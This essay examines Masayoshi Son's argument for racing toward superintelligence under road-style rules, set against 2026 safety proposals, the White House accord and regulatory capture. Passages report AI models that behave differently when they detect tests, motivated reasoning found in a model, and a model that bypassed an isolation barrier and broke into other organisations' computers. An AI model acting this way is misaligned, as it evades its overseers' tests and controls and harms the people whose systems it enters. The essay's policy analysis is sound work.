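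Son added that an agent taught in this way would also be more intelligent, because it would avoid doing foolish or immoral things. If so, companies that compete to build better agents will also build safer ones. Competition does remove faults that customers notice, since nobody will pay for an assistant that deletes their email, but it is less effective against faults that help an agent finish its work, such as the motivated reasoning that UK AISI found in Claude Mythos 5. A customer who sees only the finished task may even prefer an agent with such faults.

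### Whether this contradicts the warning

Someone can fear that criminals will misuse AI and still want honest developers to hurry. If honest developers get superintelligence first, they can use it to build defences before criminals catch up. On this reading, the Kyoto remark offers a remedy for governments and the interview adds one for companies.

The two remedies have different timelines, though. In Kyoto, according to Constantin, Son wanted countries to build trust to control the threat. American and Soviet negotiators began talks in 1981 and didn't produce their missile treaty until 1987. If talks starting in Kyoto took as long, they would end in October 2032, but Son expects superintelligence by mid-2028. He has not proposed a very modest agreement, which could shorten the diplomacy, or slowing the technology, which could give it more time.

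Schwarzman said in his closing remarks that he expected AI to change society gradually, and less quickly than some people imagine. A slow transition could solve Son's problem by leaving time to develop both trust and rules, but Son would have to give up his own forecast to rely on it.

### How well the car analogy works

The history of cars supports Son in some ways. In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, and the figure is now a little over one. Better brakes, seat belts, road design and traffic law reduced the death rate while the industry kept growing. In Britain, strict early limits probably contributed to the car industry's late start. An 1865 law, written for steam engines, limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk in front with a red flag. Parliament did not let light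 vehicles go faster until 1896.

But the rules Son mentioned came slowly. In August 1896 Bridget Driscoll became the first pedestrian in Britain to be killed by a car. Britain made driving tests compulsory in 1935, set a legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol in 1967, and made wearing front seat belts compulsory in 1983, 87 years after her death. Many thousands of people died while Parliament was learning what the rules should be. Society could bear this because each crash killed only a few people and left everyone else free to change the law.

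Suppose an industry needs 30 serious accidents to learn how to operate safely. If one serious accident in 10,000 is so bad that nobody recovers from it, the chance that the 30 include one is about 0.3%. If the proportion is one in 100, the chance is 26%. Learning from mistakes is a good method in the first case but a terrible one in the second.

Many AI harms do resemble car crashes. A model that gives bad tax advice hurts one customer, who can complain. The breaches of 2026 were also recoverable, and the labs and AISI changed their tests afterwards. An engineered epidemic or a theft of model weights would not be recoverable in the same way. Once strangers have copied the weights, nobody can recall them as a car maker recalls cars with faulty brakes.

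An AI model also differs from a car in that it can take some actions on its own. Son's message to shareholders, *CEO Message* (2026), describes agents that "think and act autonomously, working day and night". A traffic law only has to persuade drivers, but a rule about AI agents has to restrain both the owner and the agent, and the agent may not follow it.

Inspectors also face the problem that an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of them contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with a portable instrument. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software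 deliberately, but AI models now often detect tests without anyone having intended it, and testers have no safe way to try out a dangerous model in real-world conditions.

Medicine may be a better comparison. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Car makers in the United States still certify their own vehicles, while drug makers need government approval to sell a new drug. Much of the 2026 dispute over AI is about which of these systems should apply to the most capable models.

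Son's traffic example implies more than he seems to intend. Drivers must stop at red lights, and those who ignore enough of them lose the right to drive. If AI should have rules like those for cars, some authority must be able to revoke a company's licence.

### Robinson's objection and the cost of waiting

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. He argued that trial and error was no longer enough and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

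Trial and error requires a company to act on its errors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. On the same day as the report, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay supports OpenAI's claim that it can slow down, at least in raising money from the public. But the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and it launched a set of more independent agents that day.

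Robinson's critics can reply that waiting would lead to deaths. Son told Blackstone that AI would cure cancers, prevent road accidents and predict natural disasters. If he is right, every month of delay means that some people die who would otherwise have lived. One can estimate how many, and how much safer a delay would have to make AI to justify those deaths.

About 62 million people die each year, or about 15 million every 90 days. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of deaths, a 90-day delay would mean about 150,000 more deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it would save more lives than it lost as long as the reduction was more than about one in 53,000.

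| Delay | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Reduction in risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1% | 0.002% |
| 90 days | 100% | 0.2% |
| Ten years | 1% | 0.08% |
| Ten years | 100% | 8% |

The calculation counts only people alive today and treats every life as equal. It makes a short delay look well worthwhile under almost any assumptions, provided developers use the time to find and fix problems. A long pause is much harder to judge. Someone who expects superintelligence to abolish ageing, and who thinks a decade of research would lower the risk by only five percentage points, should oppose a long pause.

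Nick Bostrom reached a similar view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compared building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He advised moving quickly towards the technology and then being ready to pause briefly near the end. A pause is most useful then because researchers can test a nearly finished system instead of guessing about it. But it is hard to know when that stage has arrived, since labs under pressure can always say that the dangerous model is the next one.

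Delay can also let others take the lead. If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, two 90-day delays would use up most of the American lead, unless Chinese labs waited as well. This is a serious argument against a pause by one company, but a weaker one against a pause by all the American labs, because they are each other's closest rivals. The argument also depends on the followers behaving worse than the leaders, but the two models with the worst results in AISI's simulated attacks, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both came from leading American labs.

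### Speeding up the defences

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that the order of inventions matters more than their overall speed, an idea he called differential technological development. Son, by contrast, speaks of technical progress as a single thing that speeds up or slows down. Bostrom assumed that people will eventually invent nearly everything possible as long as research continues. If so, blocking a dangerous technology forever is hopeless, but society can delay it and speed up the inventions that protect against it. For example, a vaccine has to arrive before a new virus spreads to prevent an epidemic.

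Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out his own version in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the d can also stand for decentralised or democratic. The technologies he wanted to speed up included better computer security, tools for judging whether information is true, and cleaner indoor air to stop diseases spreading. Buterin was as worried that a government would gain total power by promising to protect everyone as he was about humanity's survival, which was Bostrom's main concern. He therefore preferred defences that work without anyone deciding who the good people are, such as a secure phone, which resists both criminals and secret police. With such defences, Son's concern about superintelligence in the wrong hands would matter much less.

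Buterin, who describes himself as an optimist about technology, did not think defence would always be enough. A year later he proposed that chips for large-scale AI should need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. This is far more drastic than most of the proposals of 2026.

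The approach works best in computer security. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software without human help. The seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. An attacker could use the same skill to find flaws, but only the defender can publish a repair, which protects everyone who installs it.

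Alignment research is a less happy example, because work intended as a defence clearly also sped up the technology it was meant to make safe. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed how to train an AI from people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. They were trying to solve a safety problem, which was how to teach machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in 2022 reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to those of an ordinary model with 175 billion. The method then helped to make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT's success drew far more money into the AI race. Christiano has defended the work as beneficial overall, and he may be right.

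Technology may prevent the misuse Son warns about only if somebody pays for the right technology in time. Companies already have good reasons to make their products more capable, but weaker reasons to pay for defences that mostly benefit strangers, such as repairs to a hospital's old software. Going full speed everywhere would therefore tend to speed up the dangers more than the defences. An investor like Son could correct some of this with his own money, and SoftBank has plenty of projects to choose from.

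### The accord at the White House

Five days before Son spoke in Kyoto, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Neither Son nor SoftBank signed. SoftBank's absence is unsurprising because it is mainly an investor, though Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, did sign.

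Trump published the accord on Truth Social as one page of text and one page of signatures. Its principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). It calls for companies to set up four layers of control.

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. They should also keep the model from entering computer systems in ways nobody intended.
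- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties for now, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", a phrase quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Unlike most constitutions, which let a court overrule the people they bind, the accord leaves the final decision to each company's own board.

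The structure resembles the one that protects shareholders from false accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress required listed companies to assess their internal controls and to put independent directors in charge of the audit. Enron already had a respected outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million in 2000 for checking its books and $27 million for other work. An auditor that depends on the client's goodwill may not look very hard, and the accord has the same weakness if companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Accountants also have detailed published rules to check against, whereas standards for auditing an AI model's alignment are much newer and the signatories are to help write them.

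The six companies already had several of the practices in place, as Deutscher points out, and these had not prevented the breaches. OpenAI's model bypassed an internal barrier meant to isolate it from the web before it broke into Hugging Face. An outside auditor might have found that weakness sooner, so the accord could help if the companies carry it out. But the four layers, as Mascellino and Deutscher describe them, include no criterion for stopping a training run and no requirement that a company publish a bad audit.

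Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, which is close to what Son told Blackstone. But Son wanted rules like those of the road, which are enforced by police who don't work for the drivers.

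### Proposals to pace the frontier

Other proposals of 2026 would do more to control the speed of development. They differ mainly in who could stop a lab.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Who could stop a lab |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | International work on tools for pacing automated AI development | Nobody yet |
| White House accord, 29 September | Four layers of voluntary controls | Its own board |
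| Bengio, 8 October | Safety-minded staff leave the frontier labs | Its employees, if enough of them left |
| Amodei, November | Compulsory testing and a wait between generations | The US government |

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI models do much of the research that produces their successors. They asked only for the ability to slow down, and left the decision to use it for later. This seems sensible, because a government that decided to slow the labs tomorrow would have no reliable way to check whether they obeyed, and such tools take time to build. The signatories also know better than most people how fast automation is advancing, and many of them would lose money in a slowdown.

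Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. So by the time the Blackstone interview appeared, Son was more opposed to slowing down than Altman, whose company he had backed. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block training it judged too risky. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

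The wait would slow the step in I. J. Good's argument where each machine designs a better one. Suppose a lab produces a much stronger model every six months, and the wait stops all work on the next one. Each generation would take eight or nine months instead. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, now doubles every 3.6 months and would double every 4.8 to 5.4 months. After two years the tasks would be between 22 and 32 times as long, compared with about 100 times at the present pace. In practice the effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

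Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on the fault. AISI noticed the July case within three days, so testers would catch a similar fault in that time if they gave the model long and difficult tasks. The wait would be far too short to find a fault that the model hides, or to settle an argument between the company and its evaluators about what the results mean. The plan therefore depends heavily on the government's power to extend the wait by blocking further training. It also leaves a loophole if the lab may sell the model during the wait, because a rival could distil it and use the copy for research before the lab is allowed to use the original.

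Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind today's models, doubts that careful people can do enough from inside the labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged safety-minded employees to leave. The frontier labs depend on scarce talent, so a large departure would slow them without any new law. Bengio can offer jobs to a few of those who leave at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

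The obvious risk is that the more careful employees will be the ones who leave. If 5% of a lab's researchers resigned, the lab might slow down very little but lose most of the people who would have objected to a dangerous release. Employees who stay can also warn the public with inside knowledge, as the signatories of the July letter did. Robinson's resignation suggests that employees get the most attention by leaving, but they can do that only once. Bengio's advice makes the most sense for people whose managers already ignore their objections, and the least for those who can still delay a release.

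### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of the idea, argues that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, a taxi company may ask for strict licences to keep out new taxis. Similarly, if evaluating a model cost $50 million, a giant lab could easily pay, but a new competitor might give up.

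Amodei's proposal could lead to regulatory capture. Anthropic has money and experienced safety staff, so it would probably find compulsory tests easier than a newcomer would. But the wait would hurt the leaders most, because it applies to a model much stronger than earlier ones, and a company that is catching up rarely has one. The rule would therefore shorten the lead of established firms, which capture usually extends.

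The charge also applies to the arrangement that Sacks praised. Under the accord, the companies set the standards, and each company's board receives the auditors' findings. Stigler could easily have explained why an industry prefers that to government inspection. A better way to guard against capture is to examine who writes the tests and who pays the evaluators. Congress could exempt small developers, have evaluators paid from a common fund, and bar evaluators from working at a lab for several years after inspecting it.

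Rules like these would also fit Son's analogy. Driving examiners are independent of the people they test, and the test comes before a person may drive alone. If SoftBank wants AI to develop as cars did, it could support an independent examiner for OpenAI's models and still oppose a general pause.
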